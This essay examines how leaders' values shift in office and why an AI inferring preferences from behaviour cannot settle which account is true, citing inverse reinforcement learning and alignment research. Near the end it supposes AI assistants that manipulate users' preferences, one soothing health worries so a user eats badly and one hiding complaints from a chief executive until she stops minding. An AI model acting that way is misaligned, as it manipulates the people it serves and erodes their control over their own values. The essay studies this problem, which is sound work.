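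The surgeon could use either idea against the chief executive. If power has impaired her judgement, as the experiments on overconfidence suggest it sometimes does, he can treat her like the smoker and appeal to what she said when her judgement was sound. If her judgement is still sound but she now cares about different things, he needs the stronger claim that she is no longer quite the person he trained with.

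Her earlier self has a great advantage as a judge, because she judges before she has power. The young Russian decides what to do with the land before he gets used to owning it, and the ward doctor can say how a chief executive should treat nurses before she has to give anything up to treat them well. She also knows what she cares about, whereas the surgeon can only remember how she behaved.

Beck objects that the young Russian has no right to give away what belongs to his later self. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by a promise, yet the young man commits a later self who never agreed to anything. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed too after some 20 years, so she may be a later self who made no promise. The husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects. She made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him,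 so he may still have some right to release her from it.

These objections weaken Parfit's account of promises more than they weaken the idea of consulting the earlier self. A hospital board could treat the ward doctor's opinion as evidence about the chief executive without being bound by it.

A more practical difficulty is that the ward doctor knew less. Ruth and Diane both used to think it heartless to refuse a desperate relative, so their earlier selves would condemn the new rule. If an old friend had held them to a promise to keep making exceptions, Ruth could not have acted on the most important thing she learned on the job. A veto strict enough to keep office from corrupting a leader's values would also block improvements.

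The wife could use her veto more selectively by asking her husband why he has changed his mind. If he says moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, he may still be a socialist, and she could reasonably release him. If he says he has grown fond of the house, she should refuse. This test allows for new facts, but it does not help Ruth, who came to give absent patients more weight. Her younger self might have heard all the facts about the queue and still put the person in front of her first.

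### Asking the leader she is now

Today, both chief executives approve of how they have changed. Ruth says she has become fairer, and Diane says she has become more professional. There are two reasons to expect a leader to approve of almost any change in herself.

People tend to stop wanting what they cannot have. Elster (1983), in *Sour grapes*, discusses the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference. If satisfied wants were all that mattered, keeping the fox from the grapes would do it no harm, since it no longer wants them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it believes it cannot have them, so its contentment is a poor justification for excluding it.

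Leaders have more options than most people, but high office takes some away. The chief executive cannot know 300 people well. It would be painful to keep wanting to, and easier to decide that knowing one's staff was always sentimental. She would then sincerely approve of not knowing them. The surgeon could tell from her approval that she had made herself comfortable, but not whether she had lost something worth keeping.

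People can also adjust their wants deliberately, which Elster calls character planning. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that, for Elster, character planning usually involves valuing what is within reach more highly, whereas adaptive preferences usually involve devaluing what is out of reach, often more than necessary. A chief executive who planned her character might admit that she misses knowing everyone, and learn to enjoy training team leaders who know everyone. Colburn regards these differences between character planning and adaptive preferences as typical signs and bases his definition on something else.

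Luc Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that sour grapes can be distinguished from character planning because only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. Suppose the chief executive says that knowing people's names is pointless but is hurt when the chair of the board forgets hers. Her preferences are inconsistent, and sour grapes would explain why. But a leader who had become thoroughly indifferent to everyone would not show this inconsistency, so the test could not identify sour grapes in her case.

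The other reason to distrust a leader's approval is that office may be a transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach people something new and also change their core preferences and goals, as falling in love does. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who developed the idea, imagines in *The Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone has a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have become vampires and tell her it is wonderful, but they say she cannot understand what it is like until she becomes one.

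Paul thinks choosing to have a first child can raise the same problem. She imagines a woman who values her life without children but who, according to all the research, would be far happier as a parent. If rationality means maximising her future satisfaction, she should have a child. But she would then be replacing the person she is with someone who has different preferences, and Paul doubts that this is a satisfactory way to decide.

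Paul writes about choices people have yet to make, but her argument also explains why approval after the event is such weak evidence that the change was good. The vampires judge their new lives by standards they acquired by becoming vampires. If every former doctor among a hospital's executives tells a newcomer that she will soon stop missing the ward, they may well be right, but she still would not know whether she should stop missing it.

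People may also approve of their lives whichever way they go. Lawyers sometimes ask whether a policy makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) argues that this standard gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with or without them. The chief executive might have been equally pleased with her life if she had stayed on the ward, and equally sure that she had chosen well.

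The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has a similar worry about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she will judge the nudge legitimate afterwards, but only because the experience changed her values. So if a board used flattering letters to coax reluctant doctors into management, it could not justify the letters by showing that the doctors were content five years later.

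### Giving both selves a say

If neither self is a reliable judge alone, perhaps they should judge together. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that someone facing a choice such as whether to adopt a child should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values.

Suppose Diane is deciding whether to close the complaints office. Her present self scores the closure at +6 because it would save time, and the ward doctor she used to be would score it at −8. If both count equally, the average is −1 and she should keep the office open. Raising her present self's weight from 50 to only 60 per cent changes the result to 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4, which reverses the decision.

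Pettigrew would give more weight to selves whose outlook resembles the present one. That seems reasonable for someone choosing a career, but in a leader's case it means that the further Diane drifts from the doctor she was, the less the doctor's objections count, although that is when she most needs to hear them. He would also give some weight to past selves whose sacrifices we now benefit from. Diane owes her position partly to the doctor's years of night shifts, so the doctor would keep some say however much Diane changed. But Ruth's younger self worked night shifts too, and she was wrong about exceptions, so weighing the two selves does not show which has the better reasons.

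The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a more promising way to connect them. In her account of aspiration, people can work towards values they do not yet fully understand. Someone who finds jazz dull may keep listening because she suspects she is missing something. She has what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on a vague and indirect grasp of something good.

Ruth could have changed in this way. Suppose that in her third month she noticed that all the patients she had helped had articulate relatives. This made her uneasy, so she spent a day in the booking office to find out who was losing places. She did not yet hold her present values, but she was already trying to find out whether they had merit. Diane can hardly give a similar account of how she came to be bored by complaints, because nobody on a ward suspects that such boredom is valuable and then sets out to appreciate it.

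A leader could invent a history of aspiration afterwards, so a note Ruth wrote at the time would be better evidence than her recollections. The absence of such a history proves little, because people also learn from shocks. Ruth might have felt no unease until she read a coroner's report on a patient who died waiting.

### Approval after careful reflection

We could ask what a leader would think if she reflected calmly and knew all the relevant facts, rather than what she thinks now. This would correct some mistakes. If Diane read the 480 complaints she had ignored over a year and felt ashamed, her shame would show that she had lost sight of her patients but still cared about them.

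But Diane might read all 480 and feel nothing. She may understand perfectly from a file that a man waited 11 weeks in severe pain, and not mind. The files also can't contain everything she would need to know. If Paul is right that some knowledge comes only from experience, she can't learn from a report what it is like to be that man.

Power may also have altered how she reflects. Colburn discusses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as the capacity to examine one's desires in light of higher-order preferences (preferences about which desires to have), and to accept those desires or try to change them. Marilyn Friedman objected with the case of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient feelings. On Dworkin's account, she should try to get rid of her reluctance. Yet the reluctance seems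 more her own than the wish to be obedient. Colburn says we distrust that wish because we think others brainwashed her into it.

The same could happen to Diane. She passes an old man crying in a corridor and briefly pities him, then thinks it over and decides that a chief executive ought to be tougher. Her pity may be left over from her time as a ward doctor, and her new job may have produced the judgement that replaced it. If so, an observer would be wrong to trust her judgement over her pity.

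*Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) makes the general point that a person's earlier and later selves may differ in their higher-order preferences too. So there may be no neutral Diane to do the reflecting. We could imagine the ward doctor examining the facts, but she is the earlier self again, only better informed, and the chief executive is the later self again.

Reflection still has some value if the leader does not do it alone. See and colleagues found that people with more power took less advice because they were more confident, so a chief executive thinking alone is likely to give her first opinion too much weight. Ruth's view of exceptions would be more credible if she had argued it with a ward doctor who disagreed, and if each had first spent a week watching the other work. Someone would still have to decide how much disagreement was enough.

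### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that human values are malleable and that only some changes in them are legitimate. She thinks AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges whether a change is legitimate by how it came about, not by who approves of the result or whether the new values are good.

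In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects jazz has something valuable in it, and spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting, and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. She proposes that the difference is how far each of them determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it.

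Ruth resembles Daniel, at least if she went to the booking office because she was uneasy. Nobody set out to make Diane indifferent, so she does not resemble Elsa. Her case is closest to Finley's, which Ammann finds neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The recommendation system weakened Finley's ability to reflect and change course, and the company behind it cared more about its income than about Finley's development.

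A leader's surroundings can have a similar effect without anybody intending it, and Colburn's definition of covert influence helps explain how. An influence is covert if it could no longer explain a person's commitment once she knew about it. For example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience want ice cream in the interval, thinking they want it because it is delicious. If they learned the truth, they would either find their own reason to want it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because people under it are not deciding for themselves what is valuable. It does not require a manipulator, since in his main example the fox deceives himself.

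Flattery can be covert in this sense. Suppose ward managers keep praising Diane's decisiveness because she controls their budgets, and she comes to see a quick refusal as a sign of good judgement. If she knew why they praised her, the praise would no longer persuade her, so it shapes her values only while she misunderstands it. The managers may not be trying to change her values, as each may only want an extra nurse. Oc and colleagues found that compliant feedback made powerful people in a game more selfish. This fits the explanation, although the game measured how they divided resources and not what they valued.

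Isolation works differently. A full diary may keep Diane from meeting patients, and she may gradually care less about them. This might continue even if she knew it was happening, so Colburn's definition does not cover it. Ammann's criterion does, because Diane can hardly redirect a change if she sees none of its results. She is in the same position if nobody contradicts her. She is free to change course, but nothing prompts her to if nobody ever tells her that she would have listened two years ago.

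All three therefore make a leader's change less self-determined to some degree, but they do not necessarily excuse her. If Diane cancelled the weekly meeting at which nurses could raise complaints, she chose her isolation, even if not the indifference that followed.

Readers of Ammann's posts raised objections that also apply to leaders. One argued that people who join a group always take on its values, first by pretending to hold them and then sincerely, and that this is usually fine. By that reasoning, a doctor who absorbs the outlook of her fellow executives has done what almost everyone does in a new job, and it would be strange to call the process illegitimate.

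The same reader described a pill that pays $1 million and makes the person who takes it 1 per cent more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so a gentle person could become a monster by voluntary steps. Diane may have changed in a similar way. She skipped one complaints meeting to finish a budget, and found the next one easier to skip. She could have stopped in any week, but as a ward doctor she would have refused the whole sequence if anyone had offered it to her at the start. A board would notice the change only if it compared her with the person it appointed, rather than with how she was a month earlier.

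Another reader objected that some good changes leave no chance to turn back, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. A chief executive who has to close a failing hospital might deliberately harden herself for six months, knowing that softening halfway through would make things worse. The reader thought such a change acceptable if the person endorsed it now and would still endorse it with more knowledge. Ammann answered that better-informed versions of a person might disagree with each other, and that nobody knows what they would accept. She admits that her criterion would sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thinks giving it up would risk much worse.

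She presents self-determination only as a starting point, and she has little philosophical work to build on. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that the questions that changing preferences raise about autonomy "have hardly been considered at all".

### A leader who planned to become ruthless

A third chief executive, Clare, cared about her patients as a ward doctor but thought pity made leaders weak. She took the job hoping to lose hers. She copied a former boss everybody feared, practised refusing people without hearing them out, and asked a blunt friend every month whether she was getting harder. After two years, she is delighted that she no longer cares what happens to anyone who cannot help her.

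| Test | Ruth | Diane | Clare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would her earlier self approve? | No | No | Yes |
| Does she approve now? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would she approve after informed reflection? | Probably | Uncertain, since the job may have changed how she reflects | Yes |
| Did she determine the change herself? | Largely | Partly | Yes |

Clare does best on all four tests, yet she is the clearest case of corruption, because her values have changed and a hospital's purpose does not require a leader without pity. We can reach that verdict only by asking what the role justifies, and her own approval does not settle that question.

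The personal tests are more useful for telling Ruth from Diane, who enforce the same rule and are equally pleased with themselves. The best evidence is how each of them changed. A board could find some of that evidence in its records, such as Ruth's visit to the booking office and the meeting Diane cancelled.

A new chief executive could also borrow the young Russian's idea without his ban on changing his mind. Before taking office, she could promise to keep the nurses' meeting, spend a day a month on a ward, and let an old colleague ask her once a year why she had changed. This would commit her to ways of finding out she was wrong while leaving her free to change her opinions. Such a promise would have let Ruth learn about the queue and made it harder for Diane to drift. Clare would have used the annual conversation to report her progress, so the promise would not have stopped her.

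## Why observed behaviour does not tell a value-learning AI which explanation is true

Suppose the hospital group gives its chief executive an AI assistant that can read her diary, her e-mails and a record of every decision she has made in two years. It could search these for signs of how she has changed far more thoroughly than a board could. Its job is to help her get what she values, so it first has to work out what that is. But even a complete record of her conduct would not show it whether the surgeon or the finance director is right about her.

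### From conduct to values

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to get a high score from a reward function, which rates how good each outcome is. The function is easy to write for chess, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but much harder to write for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, avoids this difficulty by having the machine observe somebody who already does the task and look for a reward function that would explain her behaviour.

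The method can work well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers analysed 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

To infer people's values from their behaviour, researchers have to assume something about how values produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three usual assumptions. The simplest is that people always choose the best action available. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is then proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward the person can expect from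 it and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If hearing a complaint is worth one unit more to the chief executive than ignoring it, and β is 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to hear it as to ignore it. If β is 3, she is about 20 times as likely. The third assumption is that people seek reward while also keeping their behaviour as varied as they can.

Under any of these assumptions, an assistant that saw her ignore nine complaints out of ten would infer that she prefers ignoring them. That might be wrong if she overlooks them or believes that a deputy reads them. Skalse and Abate point out that such mistakes matter less when a machine only has to imitate somebody. A route planner can be useful even if it is wrong about why drivers avoid a hill. The hospital's assistant needs a correct explanation of her behaviour because it will do things for the chief executive that she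 has never done herself.

### The price of attention

A small model shows how the surgeon and the finance director can both fit the whole record. Suppose we measure everything in units of good done for patients and staff. The benefit of reviewing a case is the good it does for the member of staff concerned. The price of attention is the good that the chief executive's time would have done elsewhere. Her concern is the weight she gives to a unit of benefit for that person, compared with a unit of good elsewhere. She reviews a case when

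concern × benefit > price.

She reviews a case when her concern multiplied by the case's benefit exceeds the good her time could do elsewhere. When she ran a ward, her concern was 1 and the good her time could do elsewhere was 1, so she reviewed every case with a benefit above 1. In office, she reviews only cases with a benefit above 5. The finance director says her concern is still 1, but the good her time could do elsewhere has risen to 5. The surgeon says the good her time could do elsewhere is still 1, but her concern has fallen to 0.2. Both accounts match every decision she has made, as does any other account in which the good her time could do elsewhere is five times her concern. Watching her make the same kind of decision for another ten years would not show which account is true.

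The two accounts disagree about whether the time the leader spends on a review would otherwise do five units of good or one. That is a disagreement about a fact, so the accounts are not just describing the same leader in different units.

Now the assistant offers to take over by gathering the facts and having a deputy meet the member of staff to agree a plan. A review no longer takes any of the chief executive's time, and its burden is 0.5 units whatever her time is worth. The table shows which cases she would want reviewed under each account, including a mixed one in which the burden rose and her concern fell.

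| Account | Concern | Old price | Reviewed in the past | Worth reviewing at a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director's | 1 | 5 | Benefit above 5 | Benefit above 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 2.5 | Benefit above 5 | Benefit above 1 |
| Surgeon's | 0.2 | 1 | Benefit above 5 | Benefit above 2.5 |

If 100 cases arise each month, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 10, the chief executive would have reviewed 50 of them before she had the assistant. With its help, she would want 95 reviewed if the finance director is right and 75 if the surgeon is. The difference is the 20 cases with benefits between 0.5 and 2.5, such as that of a nurse whose shifts make it hard to collect her children. The chief executive has passed over every case like this for two years, as she would have done on either account. Everything the assistant has seen therefore fits both accounts, so it cannot tell from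 her behaviour whether she would now want these cases reviewed.

This is a general problem with inferring values from behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain that many reward functions can fit the same record of behaviour perfectly and still predict different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, an observer could give each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function always fits the record, but it usually differs from what the person really wants. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three usual assumptions guarantees that a learned reward function will lead to the right behaviour once the consequences of actions change.

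False beliefs could also explain the chief executive's behaviour. Suppose her concern is still 1 and the price is still 1, but she wrongly thinks that reviews do only a fifth of the good they really do. She would again have reviewed only cases with a true benefit above 5. At a price of 0.5, she would ask for reviews of cases with a benefit above 2.5, just as she would on the surgeon's account. But her values would favour reviewing everything above 0.5, and she would probably say so if she saw what earlier reviews had achieved. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs about how the world works remains after observing its behaviour, and which actions are still possible given that uncertainty.

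### Planners and rewards

We have assumed so far that the chief executive pursues her values sensibly, given what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without this assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes her haste, habits and overconfidence as well as her reasoning. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. If *R* is her reward function and *p* is her planner, then *p*(*R*) = π.

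Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy π completely. In the hospital, the assistant would know what the chief executive would do under any demands on her attention, including demands she has never faced. It still could not work out *R*, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For π, one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

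Several absurd accounts therefore fit the chief executive's behaviour as well as the sensible ones do. She might want nothing, and review cases with a benefit above 5 out of habit. She might want to review exactly those cases for their own sake, and be perfectly rational. Or she might want her staff to suffer, but be so incompetent that she always does the opposite of what would hurt them. An assistant that believed she wanted nothing would have no reason to do anything for her, and one that believed she wanted her staff to suffer would try to hurt them.

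People usually dismiss such accounts by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the person's conduct. The accounts based on pure habit and on wanting the conduct for its own sake contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as possible. The malicious account is roughly as short as the kind one it reverses, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra instructions.

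These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true account was a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages that can express basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those buyers would have to specify how much stronger it was and explain why.

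The conjecture is plausible, but the argument against relying on simplicity holds without it. If a kind leader and a malicious one are about equally simple to describe, an assistant cannot use simplicity to work out which one it is working for. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer the surgeon's explanation of the chief executive's two years in office over the finance director's, since each changes one number.

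Mistakes of this kind could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to a machine that cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall from the best result under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

People nevertheless judge one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they did not get these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. The surgeon and the finance director already share some, so neither thinks that the chief executive is trying to hurt her staff and failing. These assumptions rule out absurd explanations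 like that one, but not either of the two that they are arguing about.

### Assuming the bias or learning it

Before this result, some researchers had tried to improve inferences by building specific human weaknesses into their models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette he smokes and still be wrong about what he values. Their model allowed for false beliefs and for temptation, which leads people to overvalue immediate rewards.

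In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. One that did put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, because she had passed the doughnut shop on the way and might have given in. People who saw similar behaviour by someone who had gone to the café before also rated temptation as the best explanation.

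The chief executive might similarly prefer to review more cases but give in to the temptation to clear a full inbox. An assistant that allowed for temptation could consider this explanation, but it could find only the weaknesses its designers had thought of. If power had made her overconfident and the designers had not included overconfidence, the assistant would have to attribute her conduct to random error or to her values.

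Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to rational or that observers already know what she wants in some of the tasks. They tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted.

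When Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards for some tasks, planning with the rewards they inferred for the others earned 89.5 per cent of the maximum on average. The figure was 86.4 per cent when they instead started from a nearly rational planner, 79.7 per cent when they assumed Boltzmann rationality, and 67 per cent when they assumed perfect rationality. But learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network they used for it was imprecise. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner earned 98 per cent and the learned ones less than 90.

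An AI can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what she wants. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, a version of the method without the nearly rational starting point predicted 72.4 per cent of her moves in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that had it. Yet acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, compared with 88.5 per cent for the version with the starting point. So if the hospital's assistant correctly predicted the chief executive's decisions for a year, the board should not take this as proof that it understood her values.

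The assistant could try to learn how the chief executive plans by studying her years on the ward, where the surgeon and the finance director might agree about what she wanted. It could then use what it learned to interpret her decisions in office. But this works only if she plans the same way in both jobs. Some experiments on power suggest she may not, since they found that powerful people were more confident and took less advice. If power had changed how she plans, an assistant that assumed otherwise would mistake her overconfidence for a loss of concern.

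More recent methods don't remove this difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on tasks where people's rewards are known, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without a separate model of the planner. Using it on leaders would require many examples of powerful people whose values were beyond dispute. If the examples came from people without power, the system might misread leaders.

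Errors in planning can also reveal what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer cannot tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she wants. An overconfident chief executive might reveal her priorities by attempting projects that a cautious one would avoid, provided the assistant knew that she was overconfident.

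Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the three usual assumptions before observers are misled. If observers assume perfect rationality, no departure from it is safe. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error, because observers can still identify the best conduct if the person chooses the best action more often than any other. But none of the three assumptions is safe if observers are wrong about how actions lead to outcomes or how much the person discounts the future. For example, an assistant that wrongly assumes the chief executive gives next year's results as much weight as this week's could mistake her neglect of slow-growing staff problems for indifference to staff.

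These results are strict because they require the learned reward function to lead to exactly the same conduct as the true one. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount rate to cause only small errors in conduct, but they leave the size of those errors for later work.

Most of these methods also assume that a person's conduct is settled, which it rarely is in a new job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier attempts to allow for human error assumed a person's policy stays the same, and studies people who are still learning how to act. This approach suits a new chief executive, whose early decisions may reveal more about her inexperience than about her values. But an assistant that explained every later change as learning would be accepting the finance director's explanation without evidence.

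### Evidence that could break the tie

Giving the chief executive more time would not show which account is true, because in the model she would review more cases on both. If the assistant halved the time a review took, the value of that time would fall from 5 to 2.5 on the finance director's account and from 1 to 0.5 on the surgeon's. Either way, she would review cases with a benefit above 2.5. If reviews took no time, she would want every case that did any good reviewed, because even a concern of 0.2 is more than zero.

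The test works only if approving a case means giving something up and the assistant knows how much, as with the reviews at 0.5 units. The assistant could offer the chief executive these reviews for several months and see at what benefit she stopped approving them. Approving cases down to a benefit of 0.5 would support the finance director's explanation. Stopping at 2.5 would support the surgeon's, provided the chief executive knew how much the reviews help. The assistant would have to present the cases neutrally. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system can show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. An assistant that put the saddest cases at the top of the list could similarly misjudge the chief executive's concern.

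Economists have developed a more general version of this test. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, studies people who decide how much to find out before they choose, when finding out takes effort. To separate what people want from how much effort information takes them, a researcher needs to observe one factor that changes the rewards and another that changes the effort. People's hidden tastes must not vary with either factor.

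Wang applies the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Someone offered four dollars to transcribe a recording knows the pay but not how hard the speech will be to follow. Finding out what a task involved took the least effort, close to none, when the description explained both what to do and how much of it there was. In simulations with the fitted model, halving this effort raised the average chance of taking a task from 2.62 to 8.90 per cent, although the workers' preferences stayed the same. An observer who ignored the effort would have thought them far less willing to work than they were. The model assumes that people decide as well as they can given the effort required.

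The hospital's assistant could copy this design by giving the chief executive one-page summaries of some cases and ten-page files on others, chosen at random, and recording how many staff each case affected. But it could not use her promotion as the factor that changed how hard it was for her to study a case, because promotion made her time scarcer and may also have changed how much she cares, which is what the surgeon and the finance director disagree about.

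Changing the demands of her role would provide different evidence. Suppose she spends three months running a ten-person ward, where a review again takes time worth 1. She should go back to reviewing cases with a benefit above 1 if the finance director is right, but still review only those above 5 if the surgeon is right. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect their choices. The proof assumes that the person pursues the same rewards in both. If her concern fell whenever she had power over 300 people and recovered whenever she gave it up, her behaviour on the ward would make her look more concerned than she is in office.

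Her conduct outside work raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would normally show which she wants, though Armstrong and Mindermann add that people who draw this conclusion already rely on normative assumptions. Likewise, if the chief executive listened patiently to everyone on a parents' committee, it would show that she can still care about individuals, but not that she does so at the hospital. Guinote and Chen argue that different situations bring out different values in powerful people.

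The assistant could also ask her. Her answer would be useful, but it is more behaviour to explain. If she says that she cares about every nurse, she might say it because it is true, because she believes it, or because the board will read the reply. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Her answer is more helpful when the assistant can test a prediction from it. If she says that she would approve every worthwhile review that took none of her time, the assistant can offer her the reviews at 0.5 units and see whether she approves them.

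Looking at how the chief executive reaches a decision may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, an observer who could read Alice's mind would see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's face. Nobody can read the chief executive's mind, but the assistant can see which documents she opens. If she checks the operating schedule before refusing a review, she is probably considering how the review would affect scheduled operations. If she opens the file only when the name belongs to a friend of a board member, the surgeon has a stronger case.

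No single test is decisive, but together the tests could make one account much more likely. Time pressure alone would not easily explain why a chief executive stopped at 2.5 when reviews cost 0.5, ignored minor cases during her months on the ward and never opened the files.

### Two gaps

Suppose the assistant ran all these tests and correctly concluded that her concern had fallen from 1 to 0.2. It would have inferred from her behaviour that her values had changed, but it would still have to judge whether the change was corruption, which is a normative question.

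Her concern could have fallen to 0.2 in more than one way. She might have spent a month meeting patients whose operations had been delayed, and come to weigh a benefit to a patient five times as heavily as the same benefit to a member of staff. Or she might have noticed that nobody objected when she ignored staff, and gradually stopped minding. The assistant might learn from her diary which of these happened. But it would still need a view about whether the head of a hospital group ought to favour patients so heavily, and Miller and Lessig could disagree about that even if they knew all the facts.

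Some facts bear on that judgement. If patients did worse on wards where she had neglected the staff, even someone who thought only patients mattered would have to conclude that her role did not call for the change. Such facts show whether a change serves a given purpose, but not whether the purpose is legitimate.

The assistant could survey thousands of people about what hospitals are for, but somebody would still have to decide whose opinions counted. Nurses might put the proper weight for staff at 1 while patients on the waiting list might put it at 0.2, and averaging their answers would itself be a moral choice.

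Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Inferring values from behaviour and deriving an ought from an is both require normative assumptions, but about different things. To infer the chief executive's concern, the assistant has to assume something about how sensibly she pursues what she wants. To judge the fall in her concern, it has to assume something about what a hospital owes its staff. An assistant that understood hospital ethics perfectly might still not know whether she had stopped caring. And a perfect measurement of her concern would be the same 0.2 whether she had learned to put patients first or had merely got used to ignoring nurses.

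## What an AI should do when a leader's preferences have changed

Suppose the assistant has worked out that the chief executive's concern for her staff has fallen from 1 to 0.2, but it can't tell whether this is corruption and has to keep handling cases in the meantime. With its help, a review takes 0.5 units. When she was a ward doctor, she would have wanted 95 of each month's 100 cases reviewed, but now she would want 75. An assistant that tries to do what she wants still has to decide whether to follow her earlier or current preferences on the 20 cases where they differ.

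### A model in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time after, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. They also imagine an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health because that satisfies her more than encouragement to eat well, so she ends up eating badly and is truly content.

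Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, *R*. The AI tries to maximise the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) over time, where *s* is the situation, *a* is what the AI does and *s*′ is the situation that follows. Carroll and colleagues replace *R* with a family of functions, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, one for each cognitive state θ the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change her cognitive state as well as the world. If one course of action is best according to every reward function she could come to have, the AI can take it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which reward functions count.

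Suppose an assistant could hide staff complaints from a new chief executive who still cares about them. She would score the first month of hiding them at −10. By the second month she would no longer miss the complaints, and would score each further month at +10. She would score not hiding them at 0 both before and after this change. A year of hiding them totals −120 by her initial preferences, +120 by her later ones, and +100 if each month is scored by the preferences she has at the time.

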